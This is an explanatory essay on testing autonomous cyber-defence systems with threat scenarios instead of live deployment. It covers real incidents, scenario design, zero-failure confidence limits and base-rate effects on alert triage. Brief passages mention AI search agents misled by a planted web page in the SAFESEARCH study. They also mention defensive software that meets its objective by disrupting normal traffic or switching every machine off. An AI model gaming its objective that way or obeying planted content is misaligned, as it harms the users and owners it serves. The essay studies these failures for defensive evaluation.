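# Testing autonomous security systems on threat scenarios instead of live deployment: what the tests can and cannot establish

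## What is tested, and why not on live users

An autonomous defensive system is software that decides on and carries out security actions in a computer network without a person approving each one. It may cut an infected laptop off from the network, suspend an account an intruder seems to be using, or rewrite faulty code. Without such a system, larger organisations leave this work to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that examines alerts and responds to incidents. Much of the team's information comes from endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on each machine that records activity and can block it.

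Researchers and vendors mostly test autonomous defensive systems on threat scenarios, which are written or executable descriptions of an attack's starting point, steps, target and surrounding conditions. Putting the software on a working network and waiting for real attacks is seldom practical, though it would be a more direct test.

### One night at the British Library

An outsider was active on the British Library's network at 23:29 on 25 October 2023, and was moving around it three minutes later. The library's *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024) gives a stolen login with administrator rights as the most likely cause. Investigators found the first traces on a server that contractors and IT staff used for remote access, which did not require a second proof of identity.

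At 00:21 the Library's monitoring system automatically blocked the suspect activity. The IT security manager received an alert at 01:15, extended the block, ran a vulnerability scan that found nothing, and watched the logs. The infrastructure team took over at 07:00, saw nothing obviously malicious, reset the password and unblocked the account later that day. Two nights later, at 01:30 on 28 October, 440GB of data left the network, and the Rhysida ransomware gang encrypted or destroyed many of the Library's servers.

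The block at 00:21 was a containment, meaning an action that limits an attack, such as isolating a machine, blocking a domain or disabling an account. On the morning of 26 October, the staff had to choose between restoring normal service and going further, for instance by isolating the remote-access server, which would have shut out everyone who worked through it. Restoring service was a defensible choice given what they knew. It is unclear whether isolation would have saved the Library, because the investigators never established the exact point of entry.

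The argument for giving that choice to software is speed. Many break-ins now involve two groups, one that gets in and another that takes over to run the ransomware. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) put the median time between entry and hand-off at more than eight hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025. Such a fast hand-off leaves little room for an alert to go unread for an hour, although the hand-off itself is not yet damage. Microsoft describes a 2026 case at QNET, a direct-selling company, in which its Defender product isolated a compromised computer 128 seconds after the first alert, with no action from QNET's staff. That figure leaves out the time before the alert. Microsoft's timeline shows that the user opened the malicious file between 08:30 and 09:22, and that the alert came at 09:23.

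### The tasks and the software

In *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2023), Lohn, Knack and colleagues distinguished between detecting attacks autonomously and responding to them autonomously, and found that researchers had largely neglected autonomous response. Tests now cover both.

Triage means deciding which alerts deserve attention. A mistake wastes time or lets an attack through, but it doesn't interrupt anyone's work unless something acts on the verdict. Containment does interrupt work, to varying degrees. Microsoft's documented options include isolating a device from nearly all network traffic, disabling a user's account, and "containing" a user, which leaves the account active but makes protected machines refuse it. Customers decide how much of this to allow, but under Microsoft's settings, these actions run without manual approval even for device groups on "semi" automation.

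Changing security settings involves choosing among many options. Lohn and colleagues point out that ten computers with ten programs each and ten settings per program give a thousand possible changes, about three times the number of legal moves on an empty Go board. Patching code, the last of the tasks, means finding a flaw in a program and writing the correction. A bad patch can break the program for everyone who runs it.

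The software behind these tasks also varies. A rule-based system follows instructions that a person wrote in advance, such as to block an address when a certain alert appears. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program receives a numerical reward or penalty after each action and learns to act in ways that earn a high total. A language-model agent passes alerts and logs as text to a large language model, which chooses among a few tools. In *PocketAgents* (2026), for example, one agent responds to signs that an attacker is controlling a compromised machine, another responds to data leaving the network, and the only tool evaluated is a network block. Commercial products mix these methods.

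### The trouble with live trials

Containment stops legitimate work even when it is the right decision. In April 2025 criminals impersonated an employee of the Co-op, a British retailer, and got the employee's password reset. Rob Elsey, the company's chief digital information officer, described what followed in the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). The defences restricted the account within minutes. Six days later, when software inside the network tried to contact an attacker's website, Elsey's team halted all communication in that zone. The company says this saved it from ransomware. But its distribution centres went back to manual processes, its legal-services arm stopped taking new business, and full service took about two weeks to return. Marks & Spencer, attacked the same month, detected its intruders after two days and expected to lose £300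 million in profit, according to Claims Journal's *M&S Says April Cyberattack Caused by Third-Party Impersonation* (2025). The Co-op's shutdown was probably worth the disruption, though comparing two companies with different systems is weak evidence for that.

Mistaken containment disrupts users without protecting them. A false positive is an alert or action against something harmless, and one fault can produce a great many at once. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* describes how, on 20 April 2025, administrators at various organisations found accounts locked after warnings of leaked passwords. No passwords had leaked. According to Microsoft's explanation, relayed by SOCRadar, the company had logged some short-lived login tokens by mistake and accidentally invalidated them, which set off the alerts and lockouts. Reinforcement learning adds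 to the risk for live users because a program trained this way learns by making mistakes. For this reason, *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) calls a simulator the standard place to train one.

Real attacks are also rare among the events that look like attacks. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements by Yang and colleagues, who counted between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day at a working SOC. Of these, 0.01% corresponded to true attacks, 27% to attempts that failed, and 49% to activity that correctly matched a detection rule but had a business reason. At that base rate, a day with 100,000 alerts includes about ten for true attacks, and a system that wrongly acts on only 1% of the rest makes roughly a thousand wrong interventions. True attacks arrive unannounced and do not repeat, so two rival systems can never face the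 same attack under the same conditions.

Staging attacks would solve the scarcity, and some companies already pay for it. The Co-op, for example, hires outside firms to attack its systems as a criminal gang would. But the owner's agreement to a limited exercise doesn't justify subjecting unsuspecting users to a real theft or lockout to see how the software copes. In a neighbouring field, *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also avoided involving live users when it tested whether AI search agents are misled by bad websites. Manipulating real search rankings might have harmed ordinary people, so the researchers inserted a fabricated page into the agents' search results instead.

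The last obstacle is that nobody knows for certain which events on a live network were attacks. If someone had graded the British Library's staff on the evening of 26 October 2023, they would have judged reopening the account to be the correct response to a false alarm. The Library now believes the incident was reconnaissance for the main attack. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports that intruders in its 2025 cases went undetected for a median of 14 days, so a grade given within a week will often be wrong.

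In a constructed test, the correct answers are known in advance. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) replayed recorded logs through a monitoring system and compared the resulting alerts with annotations of the attacks in the recording. It labeled alerts that matched an annotation as attacks and the rest as benign. The study hid these labels from the agents and used them only to score a sample of 1,247 alerts. Treating every unmatched alert as benign is reasonable when the people who made the recording also made the attacks, but on a live network it would mislabel intrusions that nobody had noticed. Shadow mode, in which a system runs on live data and its decisions are recorded but not carried out, avoids locking users out but does not solve this labeling problem.

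### From incident report to scenario

Scenario writers take a sequence of events from an incident report and describe it in the common vocabulary of ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that defenders have seen attackers use. The American non-profit MITRE keeps the catalogue, in which each technique has a number. Microsoft's account of the QNET case already includes the ATT&CK numbers. The user opening the malicious file is T1204.002, the abuse of a Windows utility called mshta to run the attacker's script is T1218.005, and the contact with the attacker's server over ordinary web traffic is T1071.001. A tester can turn each of these techniques into a command that a machine executes.

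The reports are incomplete, and the scenario writer has to fill the gaps. Microsoft's table marks movement to other machines as "prevented", meaning the QNET attacker never got that far, so the writer has to take the rest of the attack from another case. The Library's report does not give the point of entry.

Hicks and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 25 specialists, describe the usual parts of a test scenario: a network, an attacker, ordinary users, a set of actions open to the defender, and a rule for scoring the outcome. If the scenario leaves out ordinary users, a program may learn to defend the network by disrupting its normal traffic. Lohn and colleagues give the extreme case of a system that is told to keep malware off every machine and does so by switching them all off. Hicks and colleagues also warn against giving the defender "magic" observations that no real monitoring tool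 provides, such as a flag showing which computers the attacker controls.

The small scenario below is loosely based on the Library's timeline, without the two-day pause and with invented details where the report gives none.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Network | Six servers (one for remote access, one that checks passwords, three for files, one database) and six staff computers |
| Starting point | The attacker has a working administrator password for the remote-access server |
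| Attacker | Minute 0: logs in to the remote-access server (T1078, Valid Accounts). Minute 5: takes the first file server (T1021, Remote Services). Minute 30: takes the password server. Minute 60: takes the other three servers and copies their data out. Minute 90: encrypts all six (T1486, Data Encrypted for Impact) |
| Ordinary users | Staff open and save files. A contractor does maintenance through the remote-access server all night. Half the runs have no attacker, and the contractor's logins set off the same alert |
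| What the defender sees | Login records, EDR alerts and network traffic |
| Permitted actions | Wait, disable an account, isolate a machine, restore a machine from backup |
| Scoring rule | −2 for each machine the attacker takes, −1 for each machine restored, +0.1 for each five-minute step without a new action, −0.1 for each step in which containment keeps the contractor from working |
| End | After two hours, or 24 steps |

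The first three numbers in the scoring rule are sample values from Hicks and colleagues. The penalty for blocking the contractor is an addition, and it matters more than its size suggests. Suppose one defender always waits and another always isolates the remote-access server at minute 10, which cuts the attacker off with two machines taken. Waiting scores −9.6 when there is an attack and +2.4 when there is none, while isolating scores −3.9 and +0.1. If half the runs contain attacks, always isolating scores better on average (−1.9 against −3.6), even though it ignores whether there is an attack.

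On a real network, the isolator scores better only if more than about 29% of such alerts are genuine. An administrator's login at night followed by movement between servers is more suspicious than the average alert, but 29% is a high threshold in a queue where one alert in ten thousand is real. Removing the penalty for blocking the contractor from the scoring rule lowers the threshold to just over 1%, even though the attack is the same.

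A system may also memorise a single script, so testers vary its parts. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) ran its scenario with and without simulated users, gave the attacker one of two sets of priorities, and removed machines from the network at random. Real attackers vary more than that. Microsoft describes an earlier case in which Defender contained a stolen account and the intruders came back the same day with other accounts.

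### Four things a result might mean

A tester can run this scenario for quite different purposes, and the same score will serve some of them and not others.

The easiest thing to show with a test is that a fault exists, because one run is enough. If the software isolates the server while only the contractor is at work, it has the fault. A run without the failure proves much less, because the scenario may have been incapable of provoking it. Dong and colleagues guarded against this by first trying every test case on a baseline agent and discarding those in which the intended harm never occurred.

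Showing that one system beats another takes identical scenarios, a common scoring rule and enough runs to rule out luck. The ranking may still change under a different scoring rule. In the cyber range study, the winning agent led largely because it intervened more sparingly than its two rivals and so incurred smaller penalties for defensive actions. A rule that penalised interruptions less might have put another agent first.

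A test can show how often a system will fail in service only if its scenarios resemble what the system will meet there, in kind and in proportion. *PocketAgents* acknowledges that its trials cannot yield a false-positive rate, because all of them contained an attack. Microsoft reports a precision of at least 99% for Defender's containment actions in live use, meaning that at most one in a hundred hits something harmless. That figure does not cover attacks on which Defender took no action.

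Whether a system is safe to deploy depends partly on how much risk its owner can tolerate, which test scores cannot determine. Besides good performance, the experts whom Lohn and colleagues interviewed wanted logs for later audits, a way for operators to redirect or stop the system, protection against its theft or tampering, and evidence that it still works on a network unlike the one it trained on. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) argues that the duty to check performance, reliability and risk before deployment grows as test environments become more realistic. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of 119 publications and other records, found that even in alert sorting, the task that can do the least harm, "algorithmic progress has outpaced operational validation".

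## What a passed test implies about the next attack

A single failed run proves that the software has a fault, even if later runs pass. A pass proves only that the software handled one attack, on one network, on one occasion. A long series of passes puts an easily calculated upper limit on the software's failure rate, but the calculation relies on assumptions that attackers have good reason to violate.

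### The limit that clean runs set

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of attacks, and a tester draws n attacks independently and at random. The system passes any one of them with probability 1 − p, and all n with probability (1 − p)^n. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, starts from the same model, in which the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

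If p is large, a clean record is improbable. The usual convention is to rule out every p that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the results:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than a few dozen trials this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials, all passed | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
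|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 36 | 8.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |

A system that passes 36 scenarios out of 36 may still fail on nearly 8% of attacks, or about four in a year with fifty attacks. Showing that the failure rate is under 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials in a row without a failure. If each trial lasts two hours, as the British Library scenario does, running them back to back on one test network would take 250 days.

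These figures assume that the system passed every trial. One failure among the 36 raises the limit to about 12.5%, and a tester who wants to show 1 in 1,000 needs roughly 4,740 trials if one of them fails. A tester who repairs the fault can't keep counting the earlier passes, because they belong to a different version of the software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault. They see no way to gain confidence in the repair except to run the software for a long time without seeing it cause a failure.

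The 95% means that if the failure rate were 8% or more, a clean run of 36 would happen at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the rate is under 8%. Littlewood and Strigini prefer a method that gives a direct probability, though it requires the tester to state what they believed beforehand. If the tester began in complete ignorance, the chance of success on the next trial after n successes in n trials is (n + 1)/(n + 2). They apply the formula to the track record of a method for developing software, but the arithmetic is the same for scenarios. After 36 passes, the chance of passing a 37th is 37/38, or about 97%, but the chance of passing another 36 in a row is only 37/73, or about 51%.

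A tester who already had good reason to trust the system can claim more after a passed test, but most of that confidence comes from the earlier reason and little from the test. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who needs a median of a million hours between failures, and will test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million hours before testing starts.

Butler and Finelli calculated that if a flight-control system is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a tester running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would be 114 years. Nobody requires software that isolates laptops to be that reliable, but even at modest levels, claiming a failure rate ten times lower requires about ten times as many trials without a failure.

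If tests show that two products each miss fewer than 1 attack in 1,000, it follows that both will miss the same attack less than one time in a million only if they fail independently. Butler and Finelli report an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them all on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini give one reason: some inputs are harder than others for everybody. An attack that uses only legitimate administrator tools is probably hard for any two security products to detect, so the tester has to measure how often both miss the same attack.

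### Where the scenarios come from

The limit also assumes that the test scenarios are drawn from the same distribution as the attacks the system will face. Littlewood and Strigini make this a condition of any forecast from test results, writing that the test cases "must be representative (statistically) of the inputs during operational use".

A hand-picked library doesn't meet the condition. Suppose that next year 70% of the attacks on a company will start from a stolen password, 20% from a flaw in a web server and 10% from a tampered update from a trusted supplier. The company's library has thirty scenarios of the first kind, six of the second and none of the third, because nobody thought of it. A system that stops every attack of the first two kinds but none of the third will pass all 36 scenarios. In use, it will fail against 10% of attacks, which is above the supposed limit of 8%. Adding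 a thousand more scenarios of the first two kinds would lower the calculated limit to 0.3%, but the real failure rate would still be 10%. If the tester had instead drawn 36 attacks at random from next year's, there would have been only about a 2% chance that none of them used a supplier's update.

Nobody can sample next year's attacks. In *State-Machine Governance of Adaptive Enforcement*, Agbedo and Qu (2026) chose their 36 scenarios deliberately because they had no list of the whole population to sample from, and they do not claim production readiness. Deliberate choice is better for finding faults because the tester can include rare, dangerous cases that a random draw of 36 would probably miss, but it does not give a failure rate.

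The assumption also requires the trials to be independent, and repeats of the same test are not. Three thousand runs of one script against software that always reacts in the same way amount to a single trial. Variations on a script are worth more than repeats, though it is hard to say how much more. For instance, the 794 cases in *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) are variations on 129 incident patterns. If a system passed 794 independent cases, the limit would be about 0.4%. If all the variations on a pattern passed or failed together, the same record would count as 129 trials, and the limit would be 2.3%. For any such library, the true limit lies somewhere between the figures calculated in these two ways.

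In other branches of engineering, testers can compensate for a small sample by testing under more severe conditions. A beam that holds twice the expected load will almost certainly hold the expected one. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this fails for software because a small change in input can abruptly change what a program does, and programs usually fail because of a particular combination of events rather than an excess of some measurable stress. A defender that stops an elaborate attack by a skilled team may therefore miss a crude one that uses a file type it ignores.

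The harmless cases need to be representative too. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* discusses an early evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which detection fell sharply when the detectors faced unfamiliar attacks, but false alarms did not rise correspondingly. Axelsson suspected the organisers had changed the attacks but kept the same kind of background traffic, so nothing harmless was new to the detectors. He could not check this because he had no access to the data.

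### Estimating what a log has missed

A company's own incident log looks like a better guide to future attacks than a tester's imagination. The log will be incomplete, but it is possible to estimate how incomplete. *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (Good, 1953) gives a way to estimate, from a random sample of animals, the chance that the next animal belongs to a species not in the sample. That chance is roughly the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of animals seen.

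Here is an invented log of forty incidents.

| How the attacker got in | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Password stolen through a fake login page | 14 |
| Password guessed on a remote-access server | 9 |
| Malicious email attachment | 7 |
| Known flaw in a web server | 4 |
| Infected USB stick | 2 |
| Impersonating an employee to the help desk | 1 |
| Tampered update from a supplier | 1 |
| Misused contractor account | 1 |
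| Stolen browser session | 1 |

Four types appear only once among the log's 40 incidents, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a type the log doesn't contain is 4/40, or 10%. The reasoning is that an incident picked at random from the log has a 4 in 40 chance of being of a type that doesn't appear among the other 39. If the incidents came in no special order, the fortieth had that same chance of being a new type when it occurred, and the forty-first should have about the same chance.

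The estimate is rough when the numbers are small. One more or one fewer single case in this log would change it by 2.5 percentage points. The University of Pennsylvania's *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* gives five simulations, each with 100 draws from 1,000 equally common types. The true chance that the next draw would be a new type was just over 90% in each, but the estimates ranged from 84% to 96%.

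The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. If the company recorded which fake login page fooled each employee, most of its incidents would become unique and the estimate would approach 100%. If it recorded only that somebody got in, the estimate would be zero. ATT&CK techniques fall between these extremes, but they can still be too coarse. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites research by Virkud and colleagues on the detection rules of three EDR products. Two products that cover the same technique do not necessarily catch the same real attacks. A type already in the log may therefore include attacks that the system would miss, and the system may handle a new type well.

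Software testers have used the estimate on a much larger scale. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it misbehave. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as an animal and some feature of its run, such as the path it takes through the program's code, as its species. An input that exposes the first flaw must belong to a species not seen before. After a campaign without any errors, the estimated chance of meeting a new species is therefore an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes an error, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) also explains. The limit can be very small, because a fuzzer may run billions of inputs where a company has forty incidents.

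Many fuzzers generate new inputs by altering earlier ones that produced interesting results, which biases the sample. Böhme tested whether this spoiled the estimates by running the popular fuzzer AFL on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months, and found that the errors shrank as the number of inputs grew. So the method tolerates some departure from random sampling. However, it estimates only the chance that this fuzzer will find a flaw if it continues in the same way, not the chance that a person will find one by other means.

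### An attacker who chooses

The 10% estimate assumes that incidents are interchangeable, so the next one could just as easily have come earlier. That is reasonable for beetles, because the species a collector finds next doesn't depend on what the collector has written down. But an attacker who knows which types of incident a company has prepared for can choose one it hasn't. If the attacker does so, the chance that the next incident is new is 100%, whatever the log contains.

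Most attackers probably don't go to this trouble. Suppose that four in five carry on as before and one in five looks for a gap and finds one. The chance that the next attack is of a new type is then 0.8 × 10% + 20%, or 28%, nearly three times the 10% estimate. The log would not show the change, because every entry predates it.

Finding the gap may not be hard. Attackers can study public scenario libraries and the ATT&CK catalogue, and they can buy a commercial product and practise on it. Axelsson similarly argued that once a product is on sale, its makers cannot keep its signatures (the patterns it uses to recognise known attacks) secret, and that the more capable intruders will vary their methods to avoid them.

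The same problem affects the zero-failure limit, even with perfect sampling, because a failure rate is an average over some mix of inputs and the attacker controls part of that mix. Littlewood and Strigini mention data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. A tester can reasonably ignore such a fault if the inputs come from ordinary use, but an attacker who discovers the input that triggers it can cause a failure every day. The useful evidence about adaptive attackers, who observe the defence and change their method to defeat it, comes from letting them attack the system, as some experiments do.

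The log is also biased because it contains only the incidents somebody noticed. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues matched network alerts to eleven successful attacks on one American research centre. Four of the attacks had triggered no network alerts, and the centre learned of them from the affected users or through other channels. Attacks that nobody reported are missing from the list. The estimate therefore covers only new types of incident that are noticed, and the types that go unnoticed may be the ones a defensive system most needs to be tested against.

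### When almost every alert is harmless

An owner needs to know both whether the system will stop the next attack and how often it will be right when it acts. The owner can badly misjudge the second from a test score, even if the system performs in use exactly as it did in the test.

Axelsson set out the argument in 2000. He imagined a site with a few dozen computers that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Only 20 records in a million, or 0.002%, then belong to an intrusion. Write b for this base rate, d for the share of intrusive records that set off an alarm, and f for the share of harmless records that do. By Bayes' theorem the share of alarms that are genuine is

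b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Because b is tiny, the result depends mainly on the false-alarm rate, f. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of alarms are genuine. Lowering detection to 70% reduces that share only to 58%, but instead raising the false-alarm rate to one in 1,000, which would look excellent in most tests, reduces it to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed attacks do. The chance that a record without an alarm is harmless is no help in judging a detector, because nearly all records are harmless and the figure stays close to 100% however poor the detector is.

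His two intrusions a day were a guess. Yang and colleagues report a measured figure from the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Between December 2020 and July 2022, its network monitor raised 14,429,534 alerts, and the researchers linked 1,114 of them to successful attacks. That is about one alert in 13,000, which was rounded to the 0.01% quoted earlier.

The SIR-Bench results show how such a base rate affects a good score. Begimher and colleagues gave an AI agent 475 alerts from staged attacks and 319 from harmless activity, and asked it to decide which came from attacks. It recognised 461 of the attacks (97.1%) and wrongly escalated 85 of the harmless cases (26.6%), so about 84% of its 546 escalations were correct.

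If both rates stay the same but only one alert in 10,000 is an attack, 100,000 alerts will include ten attacks and 99,990 harmless alerts. The agent catches 9.7 of the attacks on average and escalates about 26,600 of the harmless alerts, so only about 1 escalation in 2,700 is right. The agent is no worse than before, but attacks now make up 0.01% of the alerts, down from 60% in the benchmark.

This illustrates the effect but doesn't predict how the agent would perform in service, because the two sets of alerts are very different. The benchmark's harmless cases come from cloud systems, and its makers designed them to look suspicious. The research centre's harmless alerts come from a network monitor, and over 2.5 million of them reported logging failures that a simple filter could discard. The agent might wrongly escalate far fewer than 26.6% of alerts like those, and its detection rate might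 also change.

The 0.01% figure also needs care, because it comes from one SOC with an unusually open network. The 1,114 attack alerts came from three attacks, 1,101 of them from one in which an intruder used a captured database server to scan other machines and guess passwords. If that intruder had been quieter, the figure would have been about a hundred times lower. The figure could instead be too low, because the researchers could not explain 24% of the alerts, and some of those may have been unrecognised attacks.

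The benchmark's error rates would make 0.04% of escalations correct if an attack counts only when it succeeds. That share rises to 58% if the system's job includes responding to failed attempts, because the base rate of attacks is then about 27%. The system's owner has to decide what counts as an attack before asking how often the system's escalations are correct.

For half of the escalations to be right at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the false-alarm rate has to be about 1 in 10,000 too. Because of the zero-failure limit, demonstrating a rate that low takes roughly 31,000 harmless test cases without one false alarm. A perfect score on the benchmark's 319 harmless cases would still have been consistent with a false-alarm rate of 0.9%, at which about 1 escalation in 100 would be right. Yang and colleagues note that existing benchmarks usually have much more balanced proportions of attacks and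 harmless events, and they recommend testing with attacks as rare as 0.01% of events. False alarms matter more for an autonomous defensive system than they did for Axelsson's detector, because a human operator could learn to ignore the detector, while software that acts on its own verdicts would isolate machines and lock accounts in response to false alarms.

### Claiming less

Testers can avoid many of these difficulties by not trying to estimate a failure rate and, for example, comparing two systems instead. Say both systems face the same 36 scenarios and their results differ on ten, with one system doing better on nine of those. If the two were equally good on scenarios of this sort, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. This calculation doesn't require knowing either system's failure rate in the field.

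A comparison can still mislead a buyer whose network gets a different mix of attacks, and a different base rate can reverse which system looks better. The system above has 97.1% detection and 26.6% false alarms. On the benchmark's mix, with missed attacks weighted heavily, it looks better than an imaginary rival with 80% detection and 1% false alarms. But at a base rate of one attack in 10,000, about one in 126 of the rival's escalations is right, compared with one in 2,700 for the first system. A system that is better on both rates avoids this problem because its escalations are more often right at every base rate.

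Another way is to make a narrower claim. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) observes that no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim has to be explicit about what it covers. The claim that a system "stops ransomware" is too vague to test, but a tester can make progress on the claim that it "isolates a Windows file server within five minutes of a staff account starting to encrypt its shared folders."

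If the claim covers only a few dozen combinations of server, account and setting, the tester can run them all and needs no statistics. If it covers a million, the tester can use a program to list them and test a random sample, which meets the random sampling assumption behind the confidence limit. If 2,995 randomly chosen trials all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the combinations fail. That result holds only for the combinations the tester defined, and it would still allow 1 in 2,000 of them to fail, so an attacker may find one that does.

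Tests only sample cases, but a proof can establish that a property holds for every case in a stated class, including the one an attacker would choose. An attacker limited to that class therefore cannot violate the property by adapting. For example, one might prove that no sequence of alerts can make the software isolate the password server. One might also prove that an intruder who controls any staff computer, and can send any traffic from it, cannot reach the payroll database while the firewall enforces its rules.

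Johnson and Butler warn in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only if designers build the system with it in mind. This seriously limits its use for software that learned its behaviour by trial and error or that uses a large language model. It is often easier to put a small rule-based check between such software and the network, and verify the check instead. This can prove that the software will never, for example, isolate more than three servers at once, but not that its choices within those limits are good.

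Littlewood and Strigini see two problems with proofs. A proof may contain a mistake, a risk they expected better techniques to reduce greatly. More fundamentally, a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and the real thing may differ. Böhme mentions a theft of $31 million in July 2017 from Ethereum, a blockchain platform. Cryptographers had formally proved the protocol sound, but the thief exploited a flaw in the program that implemented it. Similarly, a proof that no sequence of alerts can isolate the password server does not protect against an intruder who logs in to the management console and isolates it by hand.

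## Scripted cases, recorded traffic and simulated networks

In many tests of autonomous defensive systems, the attack is a script, a recording of network traffic, or a set of rules in a simulator rather than a real break-in. These tests are cheap, and the tester controls every condition. But someone has to decide in advance how the attacker, the network and its users behave, and a system may score well because those decisions suit it.

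### Thirty-six scripted cases

ZTGuard, the program that Agbedo and Qu tested on 36 scenarios, checks the security changes that an AI system recommends before firewalls carry them out. It does not look for attacks itself. A policy can be in one of three states, Monitor, Alert or Enforce, and only Enforce blocks or quarantines anything. Before a policy changes state, ZTGuard checks who asked for the change, what evidence supports it and whether the rules allow it. Afterwards it checks that every firewall has applied the change. If one hasn't, ZTGuard tries to restore the previous state within 60 seconds.

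Agbedo and Qu ran each scenario twice, once with ZTGuard and once with a script imitating a human operator. The script was cautious in 13 scenarios, hasty in 12 and ordinary in 11. Both runs of a scenario had the same starting state, data, recommendation and faults. No human operators took part, and simple stand-ins replaced the firewall-management products of Check Point and Palo Alto Networks.

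The recommendations were scripted too. For 22 scenarios, Agbedo and Qu took records from two public collections of network traffic that label each record as attack or harmless. They gave attack records a confidence of 0.85 to 0.95 and harmless ones 0.15 to 0.45, on either side of the 0.7 threshold. The imaginary AI therefore never confused the two, so the scores do not measure how ZTGuard handles a confident mistake.

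The outcome measure, called Control, is the average of four marks between 0 and 1. ZTGuard averaged 0.972 and the scripted operator 0.720. ZTGuard scored higher in 26 pairs, the same in nine and lower in one.

| Component of Control | Scripted operator | ZTGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability: the log shows how the policy changed | 0.472 | 0.972 |
| Accountability: the log names who acted and on what evidence | 0.694 | 0.972 |
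| Completeness: the log has all seven required fields | 0.797 | 0.972 |
| Reliable rollback: any necessary reversal finished in time | 0.917 | 0.972 |

The first three components concern record-keeping and account for about 94% of the difference. Only the fourth concerns what happened to the network. All the failures on the fourth component came from four scenarios with timed reversals. ZTGuard finished three of them within the limit, and the operator finished one. Scenarios that needed no reversal automatically earned full marks.

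Agbedo and Qu also scored the two procedures by different rules. For traceability, ZTGuard's last log entry had to show the correct starting state and belong to an unbroken, machine-checkable chain of entries. The operator needed only one entry, anywhere in the log, showing the states before and after. None of the operator's logs contained a checkable chain, so the operator would have scored zero for traceability under ZTGuard's rule, and the overall gap would have grown from 0.25 to about 0.37. For completeness, they scored ZTGuard on its last entry alone and the operator on the average of all entries, which could have favoured either side.

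The gap therefore reflects the marking as well as the procedures. When Agbedo and Qu later relaxed ZTGuard's traceability rule in two ways, no score changed, but they did not score the other components by a common rule. ZTGuard was ahead on all four components, so the direction of the result is fairly secure for these 36 cases, but the size of the gap means little.

ZTGuard lost one scenario, in which someone without valid credentials tried to move a policy from Alert to Enforce. It correctly refused but kept no record of the refusal, and scored 0.25 against the operator's 0.714. A buyer who read the Control score as a measure of protection would draw the wrong conclusion from that case. In another scenario, Agbedo and Qu deliberately slowed the simulated firewall connection. Software can detect that a firewall has not responded but can't force it to respond, and both ZTGuard and the operator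 missed the time limit for undoing the change, taking 121 and 144 seconds respectively.

Agbedo and Qu claim only that the procedure is useful under controlled conditions. Real management products limit how many requests they accept, take time to process new policies and behave differently from version to version. Other administrators may also change the same policy at the same time, which never happened in the test. Agbedo and Qu recommend that an organisation first let such a system observe, then let it act with approval, and automate it only after testing it in the organisation's own environment.

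### Recorded traffic

Researchers can use recorded traffic to test many detectors on exactly the same attacks. The best-known early examples are the evaluations that DARPA sponsored in 1998 and 1999. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory generated artificial traffic meant to resemble that of an Air Force base, added attacks and distributed the recordings to research groups. One of John McHugh's main objections, in a detailed critique published in 2000, was that the laboratory had not shown that its background traffic resembled real traffic in the respects that cause false alarms. Without that evidence, a low false-alarm rate on the recordings did not show that the rate would be low on a working network.

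Similar problems persisted for two decades. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from four leading security conferences for ten common mistakes. Every paper had at least three. In 90% of them, the data was at least partly unrepresentative of the real problem. More than half relied at least partly on laboratory tests without discussing the practical limits. When Arp and colleagues surveyed the papers' authors, 92% of the 49 who replied agreed that laboratory-only evaluation is common in the field.

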